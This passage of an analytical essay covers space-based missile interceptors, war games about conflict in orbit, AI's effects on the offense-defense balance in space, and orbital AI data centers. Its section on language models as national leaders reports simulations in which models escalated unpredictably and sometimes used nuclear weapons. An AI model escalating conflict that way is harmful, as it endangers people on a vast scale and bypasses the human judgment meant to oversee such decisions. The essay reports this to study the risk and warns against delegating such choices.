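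Stopping ten missiles fired together from one place takes about ten times as many interceptors as stopping one, or roughly 5,600 against the Topol, and a second shot at each missile doubles that. Published estimates are of the same order. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, cites an estimate by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two in reach of every point on Earth. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that engaging ten missiles launched almost simultaneously would take about 7,800. The American Physical Society studied only attacks by one or ten North Korean missiles, not the much larger forces of Russia and China, and judged even those attacks extremely difficult to stop.

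Small changes in timing greatly change how many interceptors are needed, because the area each one can reach grows with the square of the time available. In 1990 Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued for orbital interceptors, assuming they would have 600 seconds to stop a Soviet SS-18 missile before it finished releasing its warheads. Stein and colleagues calculate that the SS-18's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. With 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, the formula above gives about six times as many interceptors as Canavan and Teller's timing does if the missile must be stopped before burnout, or three times as many if the interceptors have another 100 seconds after burnout.

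The defender can recover some of this time by deciding faster. According to Stein and colleagues, the CBO seems to have allowed about 15 seconds for the decision. They warn that this gives people practically no time and could lead the system to fire at a peaceful space launch. If the launch were Chinese or Russian, the United States would have attacked a nuclear power by mistake.

Cost also favors the attacker. The CBO put the cost of a full national missile defense at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) attributes about 60 percent of that to the orbital interceptors. That is roughly $720 billion to stop ten missiles, or $72 billion for each. An attacker could add an eleventh missile at the same site for a tiny fraction of that amount. Air resistance and failures would also remove about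 a fifth of the interceptors each year, so a constellation of 7,800 would need about 1,560 replacements annually.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

The Pentagon disputes these costs. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, estimates $185 billion over ten years and says outside analysts do not understand the design. A CBO official, however, said the Pentagon had refused requests for briefings. Tom Karako of CSIS cautioned in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors the system would need. Part of the gap comes from different goals, since the CBO priced a system that would carry out all of Trump's order.

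Guetlein described a narrower first goal in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Golden Dome would combine existing systems by 2028 to defend against an attack by a state such as North Korea or a surprise strike on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technologies. Twelve contractors have passed the first ground tests for orbital interceptors, and flight tests are to begin in 2027. The Space Force will order a full constellation only if it judges the interceptors feasible.

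Funding is a more immediate problem. The Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion in one-time funding for 2027 and only $398 million through the regular budget. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators objected and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead. Guetlein warned in August that the uncertainty put the program at risk, but its deputy director said in November that work was continuing with money from the previous year.

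### How interceptors could provoke a first strike

An interceptor that can hit a missile can probably hit a satellite, and it has far more time to do so. Under the table's assumptions, a constellation of 7,800 interceptors would have about 14 within reach of a Topol launch site at any moment. Given ten minutes, an interceptor could travel 2,400 km, so about 280 of the 7,800 could reach any given satellite in LEO. A constellation that could stop only a few missiles might therefore destroy most of a rival's low-orbit satellites in a first strike.

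Glenn Kent's work on missile defense showed that a defense that can stop only a weakened retaliation gives its owner a reason to strike first. Interceptors in orbit are especially well suited to stopping a weakened retaliation. If ten missiles are launched from one base, the few interceptors above it have to stop them all. Ten missiles that survived a first strike would be scattered across a large country, so each would have different interceptors overhead.

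Guetlein's stated goals do not include stopping a full Russian or Chinese attack. But Trump's order covers missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", and Congress removed the word "limited" from the official purpose of American missile defense in 2016, so neither country can be sure that the program will stay small. China and Russia called it deeply destabilizing in a joint statement in May 2025. The American Physical Society expects such defenses to encourage both countries to build more missiles and new weapons that avoid the defenses, and Stein and colleagues think both could easily develop effective countermeasures. China's test of an orbital interceptor in October 2026 suggests that it may build orbital interceptors too, although nobody outside its government knows the test's purpose.

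Interceptors are also tempting targets. To open a path for missiles from one site, an attacker might need to destroy only the 14 or so interceptors within reach, rather than the whole constellation. The attacker would then have to launch its missiles almost at once, because an interceptor crosses a circle 1,080 km wide in less than two and a half minutes and others would soon fill the gap. An American commander who saw an attack on interceptors above a Russian missile base would therefore have good reason to expect a nuclear launch within minutes. The entanglement that makes attacks on warning satellites dangerous would be even stronger here.

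A nuclear explosion in orbit could open a larger and longer-lasting gap, which gives Russia a reason to want such a weapon, though it denies building one. But the interceptors could also destroy a nuclear-armed satellite before it detonated. If both systems were in orbit during a crisis, each owner could eliminate the other's system by striking first, so both would have a reason to attack quickly.

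That pressure could begin long before Golden Dome worked. The American Physical Society points out that a defense against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but it affects rivals immediately. A constellation of thousands of satellites would take years to launch, and a rival that expected it to undermine its deterrent would find the constellation easiest to attack while it was incomplete.

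## War games and AI experiments on conflict in orbit

Calculations can estimate how many satellites an attack would destroy, but not whether a government would order it. In a war game, people play the governments or commanders and make that choice. However, a game is informative only about the choices its rules leave to the players. In one of the best-known games about a war over Taiwan, the rules fixed most of what would happen in orbit before play began.

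### A Taiwan game with most of the space war written in advance

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 war games that CSIS ran of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. The players included people who had helped design the game and outsiders with relevant experience. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games lasted about six turns, or three weeks of fighting. In most games, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

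The players decided where to send squadrons, ships and submarines, but had few decisions to make about satellites. Under the rules, both sides started dazzling and jamming each other's reconnaissance immediately and never stopped. Both also had some direct-ascent missiles, which would greatly degrade the enemy's reconnaissance, but the United States could use them only if China did first. Co-orbital attacks would take more than a month, so they could not affect a three-week game.

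The rules determined whether American players would spare Chinese satellites, so the games are no evidence that American commanders would choose to do so. The games also don't show how much the result depended on satellites, because the designers never changed the assumptions about anti-satellite weapons. In 21 of the 24 games they changed at least one other assumption, such as whether Japan would let American aircraft use its bases. They had to be selective, since their 25 uncertain variables would produce about 33.5 million combinations even with only two values each.

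Later work makes two of the space rules look doubtful. The rule on missiles probably favors the attacker too much. China had almost 500 intelligence and reconnaissance satellites in 2024, and a hundred missiles that each hit 80 percent of the time would destroy about a sixth of them. Burdette points out that large satellite networks are hard to attack in practice, which protects American satellites but also makes it hard for the United States to stop China from using its own.

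The rule on co-orbital weapons may favor the defender too much. China's SJ-21 towed a satellite out of GEO in less than a week, while the rule assumes a month or more. A SpaceNews article uses a figure of about 200 such Chinese spacecraft by 2026, while Burdette counts fewer than a dozen that have shown the most useful maneuvers. But even a dozen could matter if China moved them into position before the war.

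Cancian and colleagues rated anti-satellite weapons "moderately effective" because there is hardly any wartime evidence. They know that estimates made without such evidence can be badly wrong. Classified US tests projected that one type of air-to-air missile would hit its target 92 percent of the time, but in Vietnam it hit 13 percent.

Fixed rules let designers change one assumption and see what follows, but a game that starts at a fixed level of escalation cannot show how escalation varies when players choose it. A later CSIS project on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan shows this drawback more clearly. In 21 of its games, the designers chose the scenario and its level of escalation, according to a reprint of the study by The Republic of Agora (2025). In others, the teams chose for themselves. At CSIS's *Report Launch*, the researchers said that some of these games became very violent, while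 in others the players found a way to limit the fighting.

### Games that start in orbit

The team playing China attacked satellites early in a war game run by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), a Washington research group. NPEC's *China Waging War in Space* describes one game of three moves, the first set in 2027 and the others in 2029. The three teams represented China, the United States, and Japan with other American allies in the region. China was trying to enforce an economic exclusion zone against Taiwan and used its space weapons to weaken the allies' resolve.

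Sokolski (2022), who runs NPEC, describes a war game in which the China team began by placing ten spacecraft within reach of satellites that support American nuclear command. The team hoped to deter Washington while keeping some deniability. Several members thought China should have held some spacecraft back and threatened Japanese satellites and American GPS satellites instead, which they considered less provocative. The team later attacked American and Japanese satellites.

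This disagreement is more informative than the outcome, because some players recognized the danger of approaching nuclear command satellites and the team did it anyway. But this was a single game, and its designers wanted to study Chinese pressure in space, so an early move in orbit was almost built into the scenario. The American team's equipment also had peaceful uses. It included commercial refueling satellites, two satellites that could act as tugs, and lasers for nudging debris. Both sides could therefore threaten satellites without deploying anything they had to call a weapon. This ambiguity is central to Townsend's security dilemma.

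An older American military exercise escalated much faster. In *Hard Lessons at the Schriever Wargame* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011), participants describe a crisis that reached the most senior leaders within four days. The opposing team had a clear idea of which events would trigger which actions. The American team had to consult roughly as a real government would, and its decisions lagged badly. It lost much of its space capability and had not recovered well after the fighting ended. Some of the lag was built into the game, because the organizers had given the opposing team a simpler way of deciding. Still, a real attacker that has planned its opening moves would have a similar advantage.

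The Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, brought together 50 experts in January 2026 for an exercise on conflict in space, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Looks at US Options for Potential Escalating Conflict in Space*. Small Wars Journal reports that they worked in four regional teams through five sets of incidents over an imaginary 180 days, judging how serious each incident was and proposing responses. The incidents began with China capturing a satellite as a show of force and ended with a nuclear explosion in low Earth orbit that nobody could attribute.

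The organizers wrote the incidents in advance, so the crisis would have escalated whatever the teams proposed. The workshop therefore shows how experts judge an attack, but not whether their responses would stop the next one. The Mitchell Institute (2026) found that frequent jamming and weapons "tests" had raised American tolerance of hostile acts, but that the same act seemed much more hostile when several adversaries were acting together. The first finding fits the record of jamming in recent wars. The two findings together suggest that a rival could badly misjudge the American response by assuming that Washington would tolerate an act it had tolerated before.

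Players sometimes respond to incidents in orbit without force. In another Taiwan game, reported by SpaceNews, one team played the satellite company Eutelsat OneWeb. When one of the company's satellites failed to avoid a close approach with a Chinese satellite, China made a formal legal complaint. The team gathered data to show that the company was not at fault.

US Space Command also began a series of war games in 2026 with a scenario about a nuclear weapon in orbit. Ars Technica's *A new US military wargame series began by simulating a nuclear weapon* (2026) reports that the games include commercial companies but are classified. Outsiders can therefore learn little from them.

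Leaders may feel the strongest pressure to escalate when they are losing a war on Earth. In a CSIS game about nuclear weapons (reprinted by The Republic of Agora, 2024), Chinese teams were most tempted to use them when their invasion of Taiwan was about to fail. Three runs ended in a nuclear holocaust. If leaders think about attacking satellites in the same way, satellites might be in the most danger weeks into a war rather than on its first day.

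### Language models flying spacecraft

Several groups have tested whether AI systems can chase another spacecraft. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a contest around *Kerbal Space Program*, a video game with fairly accurate orbital mechanics. A program controls a pursuer and tries to get as close as possible to an evader that has the same engines and fuel. Its score depends on distance, speed at the closest approach, fuel and time. The evader follows a script. *Visual Language Models as Operator Agents in the Space Domain* (2025) lists four scripts, in which the evader does nothing, makes short random burns, flees at full thrust when the pursuer gets close, or thrusts steadily along its orbit.

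*Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025) describes a competition entry that used agents based on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA, two early language models. At each step, software turned the positions, velocities and fuel levels into text. The model reasoned about the text and chose which way to thrust along three axes.

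These models handled large numbers badly, so ordinary code did the geometry for them. It calculated the direction in which the pursuer was moving relative to the evader:

**p** = R⁻¹ (**v**ₚ − **v**ₑ) ÷ |**v**ₚ − **v**ₑ|

where **v**ₚ and **v**ₑ are the velocities of the pursuer and the evader, and R⁻¹ converts the result into right, forward and up as seen from the pursuer. If **p** pointed to the right and down, for example, the model should thrust left and up to cancel the drift, and forward to close the distance. The models often got the format of their commands wrong at first, and a single worked example in the prompt reduced these errors.

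The agents finished second in both editions of the contest and were the only entries on the podium that did not use traditional optimization. In earlier work, the team had found that adding hand-written rules improved the results but made the model much worse at handling new situations. This research is recent; *Language Models are Spacecraft Operators* (2024) described the approach only a year earlier.

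Language models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, so second place probably understates what they can do now. However, conventional control software won, and a military that wants an autonomous interceptor does not need a language model to fly it.

The contest also removed most of what makes a real pursuit difficult. The programs had the exact positions of both spacecraft, the evader never learned from the pursuer's behavior, and nobody had to decide whether the approach was hostile. Carrasco and colleagues did not report on the contest's task in which a "bandit" tries to stay close to a "lady" while avoiding a "guard", whose role resembles that of the bodyguard satellites several countries want. Their results are evidence that AI can pursue a spacecraft, but not that pursuit beats evasion when both sides have AI.

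### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have had language models make the political decisions. In a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, eight copies of a model each led a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each copy chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

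Newer models have not clearly done better. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of them.

These rates are not forecasts, because the designers chose which actions were available and how the simulated world would react, as war-game designers do, and the models had nothing real at stake. The experiments are stronger evidence against letting these models make such decisions than evidence of what governments with AI advisers would do. They also focused on war on Earth, so they provide little evidence about satellites.

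No experiment reproduces a real crisis between powers with advanced AI. War games with human players don't include the AI, pursuit contests leave out politics, and crisis simulations put no real country at risk. We have to combine these results with physics and the record of past attacks to estimate how AI would change the offense-defense balance in orbit.

### Better tracking

AI can improve tracking by choosing where to point sensors, which researchers have already trained agents to do. It can also learn how each satellite normally behaves and flag anything unusual. Attackers could use better tracking to aim, and defenders could use it to notice a spacecraft moving into position.

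Hostile maneuvers are hard for a defender to pick out because they are very rare. There are about 15,000 satellites in orbit, and Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026) gives a projection of 100,000 by 2030. Suppose that one maneuver a day is hostile, which is probably far more than occur in peacetime, and that a detector catches 99 percent of them. The table shows how many false alarms the detector would also raise.

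| Chance of a false alarm per satellite per day | False alarms a day, 15,000 satellites | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms a day, 100,000 satellites | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | 0.7% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 15 | 6% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1.5 | 40% | 10 | 9% |

An operator can reduce the number by watching only satellites that come near important ones. Even a perfect detector would recognize only motion, not purpose. For example, no one could have used the altitude changes that Shiyan-33 made around the time of its weapon test to predict what it was about to do.

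An attacker doesn't have this problem, because it already knows which satellites it wants to hit. AI therefore somewhat strengthens Goodman's case that better tracking mainly helps attackers, except where defenders can act on a warning. The evidence is weak because it comes from reasoning about what each side needs, not from trials with two opposing sides.

### Autonomous maneuver

A satellite that can dodge without human approval can use more of its warning time. If it accelerates at a constant rate *a* for *t* seconds, it moves ½*at*² from its expected position. Suppose its thrusters can accelerate it at 1 centimeter per second squared and a missile is five minutes away. The satellite moves 450 meters if it reacts at once, but only 18 meters if people take four minutes to approve the maneuver.

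This would defeat a weapon that cannot correct its course, but modern interceptors home in on their targets. An interceptor that can accelerate sideways at about five times Earth's gravity would cover 450 meters in a little over four seconds. At a closing speed of 8 km/s, it would need to detect the satellite's new position from about 34 km away. Whether the satellite escapes therefore depends on the interceptor's sensor and engines at least as much as on the satellite's software.

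Autonomy may help co-orbital attackers more. A spacecraft that can follow its target without constant instructions lets one control center manage many attacks at once, and the number of attackers already in position matters most in GEO. The attacker can also use all of its fuel, while the target has to save fuel for years of operation.

The best practical evidence comes from Starlink's collision avoidance, which shows that autonomous dodging works on a large scale, though none of the objects the satellites avoided was known to be chasing them. For now, the evidence suggests that defenders have a modest advantage in large LEO fleets and that attackers have a modest advantage against small fleets in GEO. The conclusion about GEO relies almost entirely on the physics of fuel and position.

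### Finding flaws in software

*Outer Space Cyberattacks* (Lin, Abney and colleagues, 2024) presents a matrix that can generate more than four million prompts for attack scenarios, to help defenders anticipate surprises. AI could help attackers or defenders work through such scenarios much faster than people can.

An intruder may also enter a system far from the part they want to affect, so *Towards a Systematic Taxonomy of Attacks against Space Infrastructures* (Castanon Remy and Xu, 2025) records an "entry point" and an "impact point" for each attack. In one of its categories, the attacker takes over someone else's satellite and steers it into a third party's, though nobody has publicly reported a deliberate case. A state could exploit a flaw in a civilian operator's software to use that operator's satellite as an anti-satellite weapon, without launching one of its own.

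Attackers benefit from a newly found flaw until the operator fixes it, which leaves the defender safer than before. AI that finds flaws therefore helps operators who can update their software quickly, as SpaceX did in Ukraine, more than those who have to replace equipment, as Viasat did. Attackers could keep their advantage much longer on old military satellites if the owners cannot safely change the software.

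Faster repairs could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose an attacker has secretly found a flaw, and the defender has a 20 percent chance each week of finding and fixing it. The chance that the attacker can still use the flaw after three weeks is 51 percent (0.8³). If AI raises the weekly chance of a fix to 60 percent, this falls to 6 percent (0.4³). An attacker that expects a war within a month might then use the flaw immediately.

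Well-run defenders probably have the advantage in the long run, but the evidence is indirect. Brookings notes that AI can watch for unusual data that might reveal an intruder. However, the attackers who disabled Viasat's modems may not have needed a new flaw, and an attacker can still take over a network through a badly configured login even if the defender has excellent AI.

### Faster decisions

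Some contests in orbit are already too fast for people. Townsend expected users to escape a jammer by switching frequency, but Castanon Remy and Xu describe jammers that detect the switch and follow it. A defender who waits for a human operator each time will lose contact repeatedly, so both sides have good reason to automate.

Automating the decision to attack is much more dangerous, because it leaves less time to correct a false alarm. Suppose corrections take 30 minutes on average and arrive at random. The chance that a false alarm remains uncorrected after t minutes is then e^(−t/30). A government that waits two hours before attacking would still act on 2 percent of false alarms, while one that waits five minutes would act on 85 percent. With one serious false alarm a week, the slower government would attack by mistake about once a year and the faster one about every eight days. Real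 governments would look for other evidence before attacking, but the faster one would have only five minutes to find it.

In the rough model of first strikes, where a government attacks if g + ps > c, a rival's automated weapons raise p even when the rival's leaders want peace, because the government knows those weapons might fire in error.

According to Brookings, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs recommends keeping people in the loop for operations where communication is quick, and letting them supervise from a distance where it is slower. Brookings compares decisions that people authorize in advance to the automatic safety systems in nuclear power plants. The comparison works for dodging or changing frequency, which do little harm if the alarm was false, but not for firing back, because firing on a false alarm is an attack and shutting down a reactor by mistake is not.

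Governments might automate attacks anyway for fear of falling behind, as the team that stopped to consult did in the Schriever game when it faced a team that had decided in advance. Of the four changes, faster decisions have the clearest potential to make a first strike more likely, although the evidence comes from one old game and from simulations of wars on Earth. The pressure to decide quickly also depends on what a government would lose by waiting. A government that relies on ten satellites could lose them all in an hour spent checking an alarm, but one with thousands could lose some and still have enough left while it finds out what happened.

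## AI data centers in orbit as targets and as a source of power

AI may also create new targets in orbit. An orbital data center is a satellite or group of satellites that runs AI chips on solar power. Companies want to build them mainly for the power. In many parts of the United States a new data center can wait five years for a grid connection, and some AI companies already run their own gas turbines to avoid the delay.

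### How a data center in orbit would work

Most designs use a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, so the satellite is almost always in sunlight. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth.

Nearly all of that energy turns into heat, and a satellite has no air or water to carry it off. It can only radiate the heat away as infrared light. A panel with two exposed sides emits

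P = 2εσT⁴

watts per square meter, where T is its absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant and ε, which is at most 1, measures how well the surface emits. After subtracting the sunlight and warmth from Earth that the panel absorbs, Forethought gets 633 watts per square meter at 20°C and 866 at 40°C. The cheap silicon solar panels in the same model produce about 270 watts per square meter, so a satellite needs less than half as much radiator as solar panel.

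Repairs are a harder problem because failed chips are replaced on the ground but not in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9 percent fail each year, so about 62 percent still work after five years (0.91⁵). Because the failed chips' share of the panels, radiators and rocket flights is wasted, Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. The failure rate comes from a Meta cluster on the ground, and nobody knows the rate in orbit. That cluster of 16,384 chips had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, which would be 17 percent a year if every failure had destroyed a chip.

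The links between satellites limit what the chips can do. Training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, compares 8,000 racks of chips in a building with 8,000 satellites of about the same power. The measure is bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that half of the machines can send to the other half. With N machines, W links per machine and a capacity of B per link, it is

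- ½NWB for a cabled data center,
- N^(2/3) B for satellites in a cube, each linked to six neighbors,
- N^(1/2) B for satellites in a flat sheet, each linked to four.

For N = 8,000, the cube gets 400B, the sheet gets 89B, and the cabled network gets 4,000B even with only one link per rack. Laser links are also slower than the cables they would replace, unless the satellites fly very close together. Van Berkel concludes that orbit may be suitable for inference (running a finished model), but that training the most advanced models there is unlikely to be competitive.

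### What it would cost

Forethought compared the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years on the ground and in orbit.

| Scenario | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| Ground, own solar power with gas backup | 36.8 |
| Ground, own solar power and batteries | 42.5 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | 30.3 |

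Data centers in orbit would cost about as much as those on the ground if launch prices fell to around $100 per kilogram, from about $1,500 today. At that price, orbit would be 5 percent cheaper than the cheapest option on the ground. Chips account for $25.6 billion of each cost estimate, so free sunlight can save only part of the rest.

The price of $100 per kilogram depends on SpaceX's Starship. Forethought assumes that each rocket costs $90 million to build and $5 million per flight to operate. If both stages fly ten times, each flight costs $14 million, or $93 per kilogram with a 150-tonne payload.

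Forethought thinks orbital data centers probably won't provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could house much of the new capacity later in the 2030s. Its scenarios range from 4 gigawatts launched in 2031 to as much as 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030. Forethought assumes no transformative AI in all of these forecasts. AI that could design satellites and run the factories would change the costs and the demand, so the forecasts are of little use for predicting the world in which great powers would worry most about each other's AI.

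### The critics on cooling and launch

*Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) cites a calculation that one orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square meters) of radiators. By Forethought's figures, that area would cool about 126 megawatts. Divided among 1,260 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, it comes to about 160 square meters per satellite, which is large but smaller than the solar panels each satellite must carry anyway.

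A better objection is that, as *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) points out, hotter radiators can be smaller only if the chips tolerate the heat, the coolant reaches the whole panel, and the panel is light and survives punctures. Van Berkel considers passive cooling plausible, but the calculation uses Elon Musk's claim that chips can run at 370 kelvin, or 97°C. According to Forethought, modern chips slow themselves down at about 85°C. Nobody has flown radiators as good as Forethought assumes at anything like this scale. If engineers could do no better than the 1990s radiators on the International Space Station, the cost at $100 per kilogram would rise by $3.5 billion, and data centers on the ground would again be cheaper. Cooling could therefore determine whether orbital data centers are economical, though it doesn't rule them out.

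One proposed answer is to put the chips and radiators on the back of the solar panels. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a 16-megawatt satellite that is made of thousands of such panels and has no moving parts in its cooling system.

Launch is the larger obstacle. *Starmind* (Canales 2026) reviews four independent cost models, which put computing in orbit at roughly 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's plan, but the range is reasonable for today's rockets. Forethought's scenarios imply about 40 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt, so launching a gigawatt at $1,500 per kilogram would cost around $60 billion, more than an entire data center of that size costs on the ground. Musk has used a figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, but Forethought estimates that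 solar panels like those on Starlink's V3 satellites would weigh nearly 18 on their own.

### Where the projects stand in late 2026

SpaceX has the largest plan and the first American license. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved up to one million "Starmind" satellites between 500 and 1,002 km, as Riley (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040. Musk says the first could fly in the third quarter of 2027. Each would be 70 to 75 meters across, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. On December 1, Nvidia unveiled a computer for them, a version of its Vera Rubin platform that it redesigned with SpaceX, as Jewett (2026) reports in *Nvidia Debuts Computing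 Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*. Other companies' AI spacecraft might use it too, according to Wall (2026) in *The heart of Starmind*.

The license allows far more satellites than SpaceX's rockets can yet put in orbit. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, but Starship has reached orbit only twice. If each satellite weighs four tonnes, those launches could carry about 5,400 satellites a year. If each satellite works for five years, the fleet would level off near 27,000, however long SpaceX kept launching at that rate.

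The Secure World Foundation lists nine companies that plan to put data centers in orbit, five of them American (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Blue Origin has applied for 51,600 satellites. Starcloud, a startup, launched a 60 kg test satellite with one Nvidia chip in 2025 and raised $250 million in August 2026. In mid-2026 Google was still studying its design, Project Suncatcher, which would fly 81 satellites in a cluster with a radius of 1 km, close enough for much faster laser links. Google had tested its chips for radiation tolerance on the ground.

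By May 2026, China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites and had run a language model from Alibaba. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, describes the constellation as part of a broader Chinese military and intelligence strategy. The institute also wants the United States to secure a lead in the field, but 12 satellites are limited evidence for either position.

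### Scattered chips and concentrated ones

A gigawatt of chips on the ground usually sits at one site, which a few missiles could wreck. In orbit, the same chips could be spread over 10,000 satellites, and a hundred missiles would destroy at most 1 percent of them. Each satellite would carry about $2.6 million worth of chips, while Burdette puts the price of a Chinese anti-satellite missile at $5 million or more. Forethought also thinks the defender has the advantage at this scale. A rival would gain little from striking first, which is the best argument that orbital data centers could be stabilizing.

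The argument is weaker for designs that try to solve the problem of slow links. Starcloud plans eventually to dock 40-megawatt modules, each carrying about $1 billion worth of chips, to a shared spine. Google's satellites would fly so close together that debris from one could hit its neighbors. A single interceptor would probably not shatter a structure of hundreds of tonnes, since the one in India's 2019 test carried enough energy to shatter about three tonnes. But a hit could still cut coolant lines or break a module's connections. The designs best suited to training advanced AI are therefore the easiest to attack, and a rival would have the most reason to attack them.

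Scattering the chips does not protect them from a nuclear explosion. The memory on Google's chips first malfunctioned at a dose of 20 gray. If the explosion created a radiation belt that added 1 gray a day behind the satellite's shielding, the memory would reach that dose in about 20 days.

### Debris and a lopsided industry

If several powers had data centers in the same orbits, each would have a reason not to attack the others' satellites, because the debris could damage its own. Debris is a more serious concern because four of Starmind's six groups of orbits lie above 600 km, where it can remain for decades, and the FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below that altitude. Many imaging satellites, including Chinese ones, also use orbits of this kind.

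So far, though, the American and Chinese plans are very unequal. If Starmind grew to tens of thousands of satellites while Three-Body stayed small, the United States would lose far more than China from a ruined orbit, although China would still have its imaging satellites to protect.

The inequality comes largely from launch. Forethought considers Starship the only rocket on course to make large orbital data centers affordable, with competitors several years behind. It expects China's closest equivalent, Long March 9, to fly between 2030 and 2033. SpaceX has also built frontier AI since buying Musk's company xAI in February 2026. Tokos notes that Starlink's main competitors already rely on SpaceX's rockets, and that Anthropic has a partnership with SpaceX and Google has been in talks with it about orbital data centers. SpaceX could then decide whose AI gets room in orbit, including its competitors'.

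Foreign governments are unlikely to see SpaceX's orbital data centers as a private matter. The FCC justified the license partly on the ground that it "advances American leadership in space and artificial intelligence" (quoted in David, 2026, *SpaceX "Starmind" Constellation*). Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) argue in *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* that a war in orbit would reward the side that can keep launching through a long fight more than the side that surprises its enemy. By that reasoning, a rocket fleet built for data centers is also a military reserve. American satellites would be less tempting targets because the fleet could replace them, but the three sites that the approved Starship launches depend on would be more likely to draw an attack.

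Allies worry instead about dependence. Moalem (2026) argues in *Spacepower without ownership* that most states now fight with space infrastructure they do not control. A country that ran its military AI on Starmind would depend on an American company's decisions in wartime, as Ukraine has with Starlink.

### No people aboard and no settled law

An orbital data center has no crew and is outside any country's territory, so a government might expect a milder response to destroying one than to bombing a data center in Virginia. In the rough model of first strikes, this lowers c, the attacker's expected loss. But staff and national borders do not reliably protect data centers on the ground. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points to the drone attacks on data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the Iran war.

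The law generally allows armed forces to attack an object that makes an effective contribution to military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage, but this gives little guidance on orbital data centers. One could answer students' questions one second and pick out targets for an army the next, and an outsider watching the satellite could not tell which it was doing. The Lowy Institute wants states to clarify the legal status of such satellites before companies deploy them, and to treat purely civilian ones differently from those that support targeting. That distinction would be hard to apply unless operators kept military work on separate satellites and let others verify the separation.

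An attacker must also weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. It is unclear how much weight to give a hospital's loss of computing service, or debris that might hit another country's weather satellite ten years later. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' space activities, but it does not settle whether destroying a private satellite counts as an armed attack on the state that licensed it. Two governments could easily disagree about this in a crisis, and the attacker would probably choose the interpretation that made its attack look minor.

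### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It depends on being able to attack data centers. They expect that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate the others, so states would sabotage any rival project that came close to building it. If every state expected this, none would make a bid for dominance.

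The sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also discuss inspections and agreements not to harden the sites. Data centers in orbit would meet the first recommendation better than those in any desert.

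*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. Moving chips to orbit would affect both conditions.

Orbital data centers would be easier to monitor in some ways, because everyone can count satellites and each one gives off its power as heat. Van Berkel mentions this infrared glow as a problem for astronomers, but a rival with a good enough telescope could in principle use it to estimate how heavily the chips were being used, though not for what purpose. An orbital data center has no staff to recruit as spies, and Forethought expects it to be harder to steal from, although its ground stations and supply chain would remain weak points. Better protection against theft keeps dangerous models away from terrorists and other states, but it also stops a lagging state from catching up by copying,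 which could leave sabotage as its best option.

Covert sabotage would be harder to carry out in orbit than on the ground without insiders, but easier to disguise. Chips would fail often, and no technician could retrieve a failed one to find out why. An owner might therefore miss an attack, or blame a rival for ordinary radiation damage.

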